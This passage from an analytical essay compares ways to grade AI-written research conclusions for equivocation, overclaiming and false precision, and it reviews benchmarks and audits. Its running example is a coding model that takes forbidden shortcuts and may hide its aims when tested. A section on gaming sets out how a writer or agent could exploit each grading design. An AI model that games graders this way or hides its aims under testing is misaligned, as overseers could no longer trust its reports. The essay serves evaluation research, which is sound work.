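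- *Undecided:* "The model may be hiding its aims, since its reasoning sometimes mentions who will check the files. Or it may be obeying a request for care, since the drop was smaller when the notice said only 'test'. The odds of hidden aims are roughly 40%. Asking for care while saying that nobody will check would help to separate the two, because only hidden aims make a return of shortcuts likely."
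- *Verdict:* "The model hides its aims when it knows it is being tested."
- *Exact number:* "The model is 73.4% likely to be deceptive."

The exact number is close to what the careful writer would believe after seeing the shortcuts return, but before the experiment it is too high as well as too precise.

### Four ways to score them

A *hedge count* starts at 1 and subtracts 0.1 for every "may", "perhaps" or "roughly". An *open-question rubric* gives one point for naming both readings, one for the evidence behind each, and one for a test that would separate them. With a *writer's forecast*, the writer also states a probability that shortcuts will return, and earns the Brier reward (one minus the squared gap between forecast and outcome) once somebody runs the experiment. With *readers' forecasts*, raters from both schools read the conclusion and give their own probabilities, and the writer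 earns their average Brier reward.

The forecasts below are also invented. The verdict's author forecasts 80% because they are sure of hidden aims, and the equivocal author forecasts 50% to be safe.

| Conclusion | Writer's forecast | Hidden-aims school, after reading | Obedience school, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68% | 32% |
| Equivocal | 50% | 74% | 26% |
| Undecided | 44% | 50% | 38% |
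| Verdict | 80% | 74% | 32% |
| Exact number | 64% | 65% | 38% |

The two schools move further apart after reading the equivocal text because each takes it as support for its own view. The verdict encourages one school, and the other ignores it. If the true chance of a return is 44%, the four designs give these scores, averaged for the two designs that use forecasts.

| Conclusion | Hedge count | Open-question rubric | Writer's forecast | Readers' forecasts |
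|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocal | 1.0 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.692 |
| Undecided | 0.7 | 3 | 0.754 | 0.750 |
| Verdict | 1.0 | 0 | 0.624 | 0.701 |
| Exact number | 1.0 | 0 | 0.714 | 0.730 |

Only the hedge count ranks the undecided conclusion last. Scoring the writer's forecast ranks it first, but only 0.004 ahead of the equivocal conclusion. That score depends only on the forecast number, so an evasive writer who adds "50%" to the text scores almost as well. Scoring the readers' forecasts does penalize equivocation, because readers predict worse when they have learned nothing or have only become surer of what they already thought.

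A single experiment is also a noisy way to grade the two writers. If shortcuts return, the writer who gave a verdict scores 0.96 and the careful writer only 0.69. The careful writer's average lead would reach twice its standard error only after about 30 independent questions like this one.

A version of the writer's forecast already exists as an evaluation. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which a model reads about a biology experiment and estimates the probability that the experiment supports a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results that seven academics had obtained but not yet shared, so the outcomes were known but the model couldn't look them up. By the estimate above, 21 results would be rather few to distinguish a careful forecaster from a bold one.

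The open-question rubric is a proposal. Li similarly suggests that every scientific output should state both the claim its evidence supports and the stronger claim it doesn't support. Here the supported claim would be that this notice reduces shortcuts on these tasks, and the unsupported claim would be that the model hides its aims. Li's framework is conceptual, and Li did not test whether graders could apply it.

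### Rewarding text that helps readers predict

The readers' forecasts follow a method adapted from *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), which calls a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions about related questions. When readers are 70% sure of an answer after reading the text, they should be right 70% of the time, whatever words the text used to express doubt.

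Band and colleagues first taught Llama 2 7B, a small open model, to express doubt. They had it write many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model merged these into one, with confidence set by how often each claim appeared. If the same answer to a question appeared in nine of ten drafts, the merged paragraph would give it about 90% confidence. They then fine-tuned the small model on the merged paragraphs.

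The second step was reinforcement learning on trivia questions with known answers. The model wrote a paragraph on a question's topic, and a reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. The reward is −0.11 for a probability of 0.9, −0.69 for 0.5, and −3.0 for 0.05. Vague text scores badly because it leaves the reader guessing, and confident text that misleads scores far worse. To save money, two fine-tuned models replaced the human reader during training. One listed the answers that a paragraph suggested, and the other gave each a probability.

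Band and colleagues compared the calibrated model with a version they had trained only to be correct. Readers of the calibrated model's text made much better calibrated predictions, with accuracy as good or better. This held on trivia for both human and simulated readers, and on science and biomedical questions outside the training data for simulated readers. Calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although GPT-4 had far more knowledge. The model's stated confidence also varied widely, so it wasn't just repeating its average accuracy.

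The worked example differs from these experiments in ways that could matter. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew, which researchers from rival schools won't do. Many of the model's confidence statements were plain percentages, so readers had little to interpret. Every question also had a known answer. Using the method with committed experts on an open research question is therefore a proposal that these experiments didn't test. Later methods such as RLCR, by Damani and colleagues, also use a proper scoring rule, but they score the number the model states about its own answer, with no reader involved.

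Their experiments also show how much it matters who chooses the claim. During training the question came from a dataset, so a safe remark that didn't help answer it received no reward. In a later test the model wrote biographies, and the graders checked the claims it chose to make. Even the model that had gone through only the first step was more accurate in this test than the one trained for correctness. Band and colleagues attribute this surprising result to that model's less precise claims, which still counted as correct. In one biography the fully trained model was "certain" that the designer Rory Byrne had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars, much as the climate authors had given high confidence to statements nobody could refute.

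### Who can judge whether a question is open?

Graders using the open-question rubric have to tell a real alternative from an invented one. TASTE offers some evidence of how hard that might be, although it covers research proposals, not conclusions. For each pair of proposals, a model has to say which one a strongly confident researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would score 77% on this task. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, and the other 18 models scored lower, down to about 41%.

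With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. By a rough calculation, the best of 19 guessers would reach 60% close to half the time. Fable 5 probably wasn't just lucky, because it rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer and improved about as much in a second format. But the evidence that any model can do this task is weak, since all the others scored within two standard deviations of chance.

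Some of the models' mistakes would carry over to grading conclusions. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues showed them examples of researchers' past choices, the models often focused on which techniques each researcher liked. A judge that learns this way from a divided panel might learn each rater's school of thought but little about evidence.

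Readers of Baig and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models. One commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models had no web search. Both could well do better with more time. Still, a developer who scores thousands of conclusions in training is unlikely to have an expert spend more than ten minutes on each one.

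Discussion alone didn't bring the experts closer together. Researchers talked in pairs, and Baig and colleagues compared each pair's judgments with those of another pair who had read the same proposals. Agreement between pairs was 53% before the discussions and 49% after them. It rose only among judgments held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. Those made up 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. A panel that talks until it agrees may reach a view that another panel wouldn't share.

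In the recorded discussions, about a third of disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing earlier work, which a clearer write-up might fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and these are the disagreements a deciding experiment could help with. But 21% came from different views on importance, novelty or tractability, which no result will settle. A rubric that demands a deciding experiment therefore suits the dispute over hidden aims, but would be unfair to a conclusion that is undecided because people value different things.

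Models do much better when they are scored by experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight fixed AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert on each task with less than half the experimental computing (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models may be good at experiments and poor at judging ideas, or the opinions of experts who so often disagree may be a poor standard. Either would be a reason to score conclusions by outcomes where possible. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger sample for testing models as judges, with 1,099 machine-learning proposals labelled with conference reviewers' scores for soundness, but these scores are also opinions.

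### Gaming the designs

A writer can honestly lower the hedge count by replacing "may be hiding its aims" with "has a 40% chance of hiding its aims", but deleting the doubt lowers it just as much and takes less thought.

An agent can score points on the open-question rubric by filling in a template. Suppose an agent removes half of a model's training data, and accuracy drops from 90% to 60% in all ten runs, each with a different random seed. The agent could write: "The drop may come from the missing data, since models usually need data to learn. Or it may come from unlucky seeds, since results vary from seed to seed. Rerunning with new seeds would separate these." A lazy judge would award three points because the answer names two readings, offers something in support of each and describes a test, even though the same drop across ten seeds already all but rules out the second reading.

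Requiring odds makes the template riskier. If the agent puts unlucky seeds at 40%, and new seeds really have a 1% chance of restoring accuracy, the agent loses an expected 0.39², or about 0.15 points, when somebody runs the test. If graders run only one such test in ten, the expected loss is 0.015. The agent would still gain from including the fake alternative if the rubric gave more credit than that on the same scale. Rubric points for undecided conclusions therefore have to be small, or somebody has to check whether the question is open before awarding them. Raters from each school could help by saying whether the text states their own reading fairly, since none of them would recognise "unlucky seeds" as theirs.

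The writer's forecast has the opposite weakness, because it rewards easy questions. A forecast that the new notice will leave shortcuts below 50% of runs is perhaps 99% likely to be right, and scores about 0.99 on average, compared with 0.754 for the useful test. Both schools expect that result, so neither learns anything from it. A grader could give credit only for improvement over what readers would have predicted without the conclusion, which is close to zero for the easy test. But the writer could then pick trivia that no one else knows, such as how often the model takes shortcuts in files whose names begin with "a", so it seems safer for someone else to choose the question.

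A little evidence suggests that models are weakest at choosing research questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. The comparison tested skill, and a model under training would also have an incentive to choose poor questions.

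Both forecast designs depend on somebody running the experiment. If unrun tests get a comfortable default score, a writer with nothing to say can propose retraining the model from scratch and never have the forecast checked. If they get zero, the writer will propose whatever is easiest to run. A grader could instead limit the resources a test may use, wait until the writer has committed to a forecast, then run one test in ten at random and count its result ten times. The average reward is the same as if every test ran, though much noisier. The draw must not depend on the forecast, or a writer could gain by stating whatever forecast gets an awkward test dropped. On a small scale, graders can avoid running new tests by using finished but unpublished experiments, as OpenAI did for Bio-Probe.

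A writer can game readers' forecasts by adjusting the stated number to offset their starting views. Suppose raters from the obedience school start at 32% and move only halfway towards whatever number the conclusion states. To bring them to the honest 44%, the writer has to say 56%, so a panel of only these raters would train the model to overclaim. A panel of hidden-aims raters, who start at 68%, would train it to say 20%. With both schools on the panel, the best number is 38%, which is much closer to 44% because the two distortions nearly cancel. This is a reason to include rival raters even when their disagreement is a nuisance. A mixed panel works less well if one school is more stubborn than the other, and it does nothing to reward reasons, since a bare "44%" from a trusted model would score as well as a full argument.

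### The case for a plain penalty

A grader could accept all of this and still prefer to deduct points for ambiguity. Raters who disagree about hidden aims can agree on whether a text contains "may", and neither school can skew the count. The alternatives require either the kind of judgment that models and experts struggled with in TASTE, or experiments that take weeks when scores are needed immediately for training. An honest writer can avoid the deduction by giving odds. Even a wrong verdict can be useful, because "The model hides its aims" gives the obedience school a reason to run the experiment, while an undecided paragraph may give nobody one. A field with active critics might therefore learn faster from wrong verdicts than from undecided ones.

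Those are real advantages, but agreement on the count helps little when the count ranks the equivocal conclusion above the undecided one. An honest writer who switches to odds only ties with the verdict and the equivocation, and any existing preference for confident text then breaks the tie. The argument from bold errors also depends on critics who check the conclusions. A human school that publishes a false verdict faces a rival school of similar size, but an AI system can write thousands of conclusions that all err in the same direction, because the same graders trained it. Suppose 60% of the raters belong to the hidden-aims school and each rater rewards only agreement. The verdict for hidden aims then averages 0.6 and the opposite verdict 0.4. If the penalty on "undecided" is large enough to rule it out, the model will report hidden aims every time, even though the evidence made them only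 40% likely.

The grader could keep most of the benefit with a narrower penalty, by deducting points from any conclusion that doesn't say what result would count against it. Raters can apply this without deciding which school is right. The equivocal conclusion would lose points, as would "73.4% likely to be deceptive" until its author says what would change the number. The undecided conclusion would not, nor would a verdict that comes with a test. This is also only a proposal, based on a guess that raters from rival schools would agree more often on what could refute a claim than on whether it is true. A developer could check that guess with a few dozen conclusions and a panel from both schools.

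## Detecting overclaiming, equivocation and false precision

A developer who adds an ambiguity penalty has to test the same model for both overclaiming and hedging to know whether it has become clearer or only more confident. If the developer tested only for overclaiming, a model could get full marks by always writing "undecided", and if only for hedging, by always picking a side.

### Data that settle the question and data that can't

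A tester can build both kinds of data for the dispute over the coding model that takes forbidden shortcuts. The invented logs come from runs with the new notice, which asks for care and says that nobody will check. To keep the sums simple, suppose shortcuts occur in 20% of these runs if the model has hidden aims and in 5% if it is obedient. A log with s shortcuts in n runs then favors hidden aims by a factor of

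(0.20/0.05)^s × (0.80/0.95)^(n − s).

Two shortcuts in 20 runs give a factor of 0.73, which hardly changes the odds, while 20 shortcuts in 100 runs give a factor of more than a million. Both logs use the same wording for the same experiment, so a model can't pass by noticing that a condition is missing.

The prompt should state the two rates and say that the explanations start out equally likely, so that the inference is easy. Then, if a model can work out the factor when asked but still announces a verdict on the first log, weak reasoning isn't the cause. But real explanations seldom predict exact rates, so a model that passes this test might still overclaim in real research.

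Here are invented counts for a model trained without an ambiguity penalty and a copy trained with one. For simplicity, every verdict on decisive data is correct.

| | No penalty: verdict | No penalty: "undecided" | Penalty: verdict | Penalty: "undecided" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 decisive datasets | 80 | 20 | 96 | 4 |
| 100 undecidable datasets | 30 | 70 | 65 | 35 |

With the penalty, excess hedging (answering "undecided" on decisive data) falls from 20% to 4%. But overclaiming (giving a verdict on undecidable data) rises from 30% to 65%, and total errors rise from 50 to 69. A developer who tested only decisive data would miss the increase in overclaiming and call the penalty a success.

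The counts can also show whether the penalty changed how well the model tells the two kinds of data apart or only how readily it gives a verdict. Suppose that the model forms an internal estimate of how decisive the data are, that these estimates are normally distributed within each group, and that the model gives a verdict whenever its estimate passes a threshold. The distance between the two group averages, in standard deviations, is then the difference between the normal scores of the two verdict rates. This is about 1.37 both without the penalty (0.84 − (−0.52)) and with it (1.75 − 0.39). In this example, the penalty lowered the threshold without changing how well the model tells the two kinds of data apart.

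A model could learn to write "undecided" whenever the numbers look small, so the tester should also score the experiment the model proposes. In the previous section's example, where the careful writer gave hidden aims a 40% probability, the experiment with the new notice would provide about 0.27 bits of information on average, out of the 0.97 needed to settle the question. A generic proposal such as "rerun with new seeds" would provide almost none.

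### What existing paired tests have found

Several benchmarks already use matched questions, but none tests an ambiguity penalty. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models questions about Arctic science both with and without the correct answer present. The models declined to answer between 0% and 63% of the time when the correct answer was present, and removing it raised that rate by only 5 percentage points on average. A model that often declines may therefore do so largely regardless of whether the correct answer is available. No expert checked the questions, so some "correct" answers may be wrong, which would shrink the measured effect.

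The same problem arises when agents must decide whether to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks, one in which the agent should act and a close variant in which it should hold back. Thirty of the pairs involve conflicting evidence, and these are the closest to an undecided research question. They deserve extra weight because *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites one benchmark in which models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted, and a study of small models in which telling them to abstain worked when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. That paper's own questions have some parts that the evidence answers and some that it doesn't. Research reports usually do too, so calling a whole report "undecided" would be wrong about the settled parts.

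*PRIME* (2026) introduces SUFFICE, a benchmark that counts both the unsupported conclusions an agent draws and the conclusions it misses while collecting evidence on a limited budget. SUFFICE scores agents with programs rather than an LLM judge, so a judge's dislike of hedged wording can't affect the result.

*Wrong with Confidence* removed the main entity from each of 142 factual questions. For instance, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The shortened questions varied in how much they still narrowed down the answer. Five open-weight models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of these prompts. They answered the rest, and their error rate on attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers mentioned the missing context or stated what the model had assumed.

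Two raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both checked for correctness, but both had marked many requests for the missing information as errors when these were the right response. Their high agreement hid the problem, which an audit corrected by reclassifying 247 replies. Testers who grade undecided conclusions should therefore set a rule for scoring them in advance, then check a sample of the labels against it.

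### Can models tell what compelling evidence looks like?

The invented shortcut logs are much tidier than real science. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, a benchmark called EDB-Bio built from published results in three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which traits. The model reads a hypothesis and up to 16 related results, then gives the probability that a withheld experiment supports the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses in each area are supported, and a model that always gives 50% has an average squared error of 0.25.

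| Model | Average squared error | Chance of ranking a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 0.334 | 66% |
| Same model, trained on the Brier reward | 0.193 | 77% |

The frontier models could often tell which hypotheses were more likely, but their probabilities were so far off that a constant 50% would have scored better. Igoe and colleagues call the models "underconfident", meaning that hypotheses turned out to be supported more often than the models predicted. This differs from hedging, because a model that assigns 10% when the true probability is 40% is wrongly making a strong claim that the hypothesis is false.

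The benchmark's design partly explains the low numbers. In the drug data, only about 9% of all measurements show a significant effect, so a model with knowledge of the field would reasonably start with a low estimate. Telling the models to start from 50% improved calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result moved a model's belief, compared with how far it should have. Every model overreacted. The untrained Qwen3 was the worst, with updates about eight times too large in log odds, so a result that should move a belief from 50% to 57% would move it to about 91%. Training on the Brier reward brought the updates close to the right size. The measure somewhat exaggerates overreaction for models that write out their probabilities, because random variation between answers looks like an update that the evidence didn't justify.

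The two-by-two table can miss one form of overclaiming. A model could answer "undecided" at the right times and still change its stated probability too much whenever a new result arrives. The tester can check for this by adding results one at a time and recording the stated probability after each. It also helps to shuffle the results, since their order shouldn't affect the answer. Order did affect the answers in EDB-Bio, where one trained version gave extra weight to whatever came first.

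The evidence sets are split roughly equally into rich, moderate and poor, because a calibrated model should stay uncertain when the evidence is inconclusive. The scores in the table combine all three, so they can't show whether the models were less certain when the evidence was poorer. The dataset is public, so comparing the three groups would be quick. However, a model may still be able to answer a question when the evidence is poor. On the genetic questions, one trained version gave the correct answer an average probability of 73% before it saw any evidence. A tester should first ask each question without evidence and set aside those the model can already answer.

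### Asking rival readers what the text claims

Detecting equivocation requires human readers, because equivocation depends on what different people take from the same words. The tester recruits readers from both schools and asks them to set aside their own views and judge whether the conclusion favors hidden aims, favors obedience, or treats the evidence as inconclusive. Readers also quote the sentence that led them to their answer, which makes it harder for them to substitute their own opinion.

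Suppose eight readers from each school restate four conclusions. The counts are invented and list the three answers in that order. Agreement is the share of reader pairs that gave the same answer.

| Conclusion | Hidden-aims school | Obedience school | Agreement within a school | Agreement between schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocal | 7 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 6 / 2 | 66% | 3% |
| Merely vague | 3 / 2 / 3 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 25% | 33% |
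| Undecided | 1 / 0 / 7 | 0 / 1 / 7 | 75% | 77% |
| Verdict | 8 / 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 100% |

Readers of a vague text disagree even within their own school, while readers of an equivocal text mostly agree within their school but disagree with other schools. Dong and colleagues similarly distinguished readers who are unsure from readers who contradict each other, but here the tester knows which school each reader belongs to.

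An undecided conclusion passes this test, but an unsupported verdict gets the highest score, so a developer who used only this test would be training models to overclaim. Careless reading can also look like equivocation, so the set should include a few unambiguous statements. If readers from different schools disagree about those, the cause is their reading rather than the wording.

Sixteen expert readers per conclusion is far too many for training, but feasible for auditing a few dozen conclusions before and after a penalty is introduced. Using LLMs to stand in for readers from the two schools would be cheaper, but the tester would first have to check them against real readers, because an LLM judge failed to spot hidden disagreement in policy texts.

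### Testing the numbers

Rerunning an analysis shows how many digits of its result are informative. Suppose an AI assistant analyzes the same shortcut logs ten times and puts the probability of hidden aims at 31, 44, 37.5, 52, 28, 41, 35, 47, 39 and 33%. The standard deviation is about 7.5 points, so the half point in "37.5%" is not informative. Rounding every answer to the nearest ten would typically raise the spread only to about 8 points, so reporting "about 40%" instead would lose almost no information.

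A small spread doesn't prove that a number is sound, since a model might write 37.5% every time out of habit. Reordering the evidence or rewording the question between runs makes this less likely. For a measured quantity, the tester should also repeat the experiment, because reanalyzing one log can't show how much the data would vary. Two shortcuts in 20 runs is a rate of 10% with a standard error of nearly 7 points, so "10.0%" would be false precision however many times the model repeated it.

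Ranges should also be checked for coverage, a test that even frontier models failed in the forecasting work described earlier. Invented data make this easier because the tester knows the true rate. If each model gives 100 ranges, a fall in coverage from 90% to 80% is only about twice its standard error, so several hundred ranges per model would be safer. The interval score should be reported alongside coverage, because otherwise a model could pass by stating enormous ranges.

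If the grader penalizes probabilities within some band, answers may cluster just outside it. If the band runs from 40% to 60%, a cluster around those values isn't enough to show this, because models tend to give round numbers anyway. In Igoe and colleagues' study, the models that wrote out probabilities used fewer than 100 different values over 13,056 answers. A better test would set the edges of the band at less round numbers, such as 43% and 57%, and compare the answers with those of a copy trained without the penalty. If 57% becomes common only in the penalized copy, rounding can't explain it.

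Outcomes provide a second check, because claims moved from 50% to 57% should still come true about half the time. With 200 such claims, that 7-point gap would be about two standard errors. If writers may use two hedges without penalty, an unusual number of texts with exactly two would be a similar sign.

### Why counting hedge words misleads

Counting hedges before and after the penalty can't replace these checks, because it doesn't distinguish dropping needless caveats from dropping necessary ones. If the penalty works at all, the count will fall either way. In the invented table above, the same drop would appear both on the 16 datasets where the model became more accurate and on the 35 where it began to overclaim.

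Hedges were a poor guide to error even without a penalty. In *Wrong with Confidence*, three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, though some of these included mild qualifiers such as "likely". Wrong answers were hedged 27.3% of the time when part of the question was missing and 22.3% when it was complete, a difference that could be due to chance. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one would sound less certain only slightly more often than not (a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). A tester would do better to count how often the model's answers identify the missing information.

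Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, use the absence of hedges as a sign of overconfidence. In their hedging audit, Gemini 3.5 Flash searched for contested topics on which GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, answered without any hedge from a fixed list. A topic counted if more than 33% of the answers were unhedged, on the assumption that a well-calibrated model would hedge at least 67% of the time.

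The audit can go wrong by assuming that hedge words show how uncertain a claim is. "Studies disagree about whether seed oils cause inflammation" has no typical hedge word, while "Seed oils probably cause inflammation" has one. A count could flag the first sentence as overconfident and pass the second, which makes the stronger claim. An ambiguity penalty based on the same word list would penalize the second sentence as ambiguous and pass the first. The audit instructions also cover only missing hedges on contested topics, so the audit would not flag a model that added "perhaps" to everything.

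The more useful contribution is a way to keep auditors from overclaiming. An auditor who tests 30 topics at the usual 5% significance level should expect one or two false alarms even if the model behaves well on all of them. In DISCO, Madras and colleagues' method, the auditor fixes the statistical test for each claim before collecting answers. A separate model then writes the questions without seeing earlier results. Each claim has an evidence score that starts at 1 and is multiplied after each batch of answers by a factor chosen so that a false claim's score averages no more than 1.

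The auditor keeps only claims with high scores, and the required score rises with the number of claims tried. In the basic version of the rule, an auditor who tries ten claims and accepts a false-discovery rate of 10% can report a single claim if it scores at least 100, or five claims if each scores at least 20.

Madras and colleagues then retested every reported claim with 100 new questions. These are the averages per run for the hedging audit.

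| How the auditor found its claims | Claims reported | Claims that held up | Estimated share of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the model about itself | 7.5 | 0.9 | 100% |
| Sampled a fixed list of topics | 1.9 | 0 | 98% |
| Chose edge cases in response to earlier answers | 7.5 | 5.2 | 15% |
| Kept a research log over several rounds | 7.5 | 6.2 | 14% |
| DISCO | 12.0 | 11.7 | 1% |

(The last two columns use different statistical methods, so they don't match exactly.)

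Asking a model when it leaves out hedges was close to useless, so a developer shouldn't rely on a model's own account of what a penalty did to it. DISCO did very well, but a simpler statistical rule without its guarantee did about as well, with 12.0 of its 12.4 claims holding up when retested. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from testing each claim at all. However, the retests counted the same listed words, so they confirm that GPT-4o-mini leaves out those words on those topics but don't show whether it was overconfident there.

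### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows what an ambiguity penalty does to research conclusions. To find out, researchers would need to train two copies of one model that differ only in whether the reward includes the penalty, then run all of the tests above on both. The image captioning study made this training comparison, but it had no test that separated what the picture could settle from what it couldn't.

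The experiment should also vary how often the grader catches wrong verdicts, because weak checking can encourage overclaiming as much as the penalty does. That makes four versions, with and without the penalty under both strong and weak checking. A fifth could try the narrower penalty on conclusions that don't specify what would count against them. Each version needs several training runs, since runs with identical settings can differ by chance. The researchers should also report whether the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, which can turn a small penalty into a large one.

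An 80% chance of detecting a rise in overclaiming from 30% to 35% would require about 1,400 undecidable datasets per version, or fewer if all versions answer the same ones. A program can easily generate that many, but human readers are expensive, so they would see only a sample.

| If the penalty causes | Then, compared with the copy trained without it |
|---|---|
| Less needless hedging and nothing else | Fewer "undecided" answers on decisive data, with the other results unchanged |
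| Overclaiming | More verdicts on undecidable data |
| Equivocation | Rival schools disagree more about what the text says, while readers within each school still agree |
| False precision | More digits without a smaller spread over reruns, lower coverage, or answers just outside the penalized band |

The researchers should write down these predictions before training, and how large a change would count. They should also hold back a whole field for the final test. When Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on the third, it kept more than half of its improvement in calibration but almost none of its improvement in telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. Even the calibration improvement may have come from learning that half of the hypotheses in every area were supported. A model that stops overclaiming on shortcut logs may likewise have learned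 how often the tester uses undecidable data, so the share of undecidable data should differ between training and testing.
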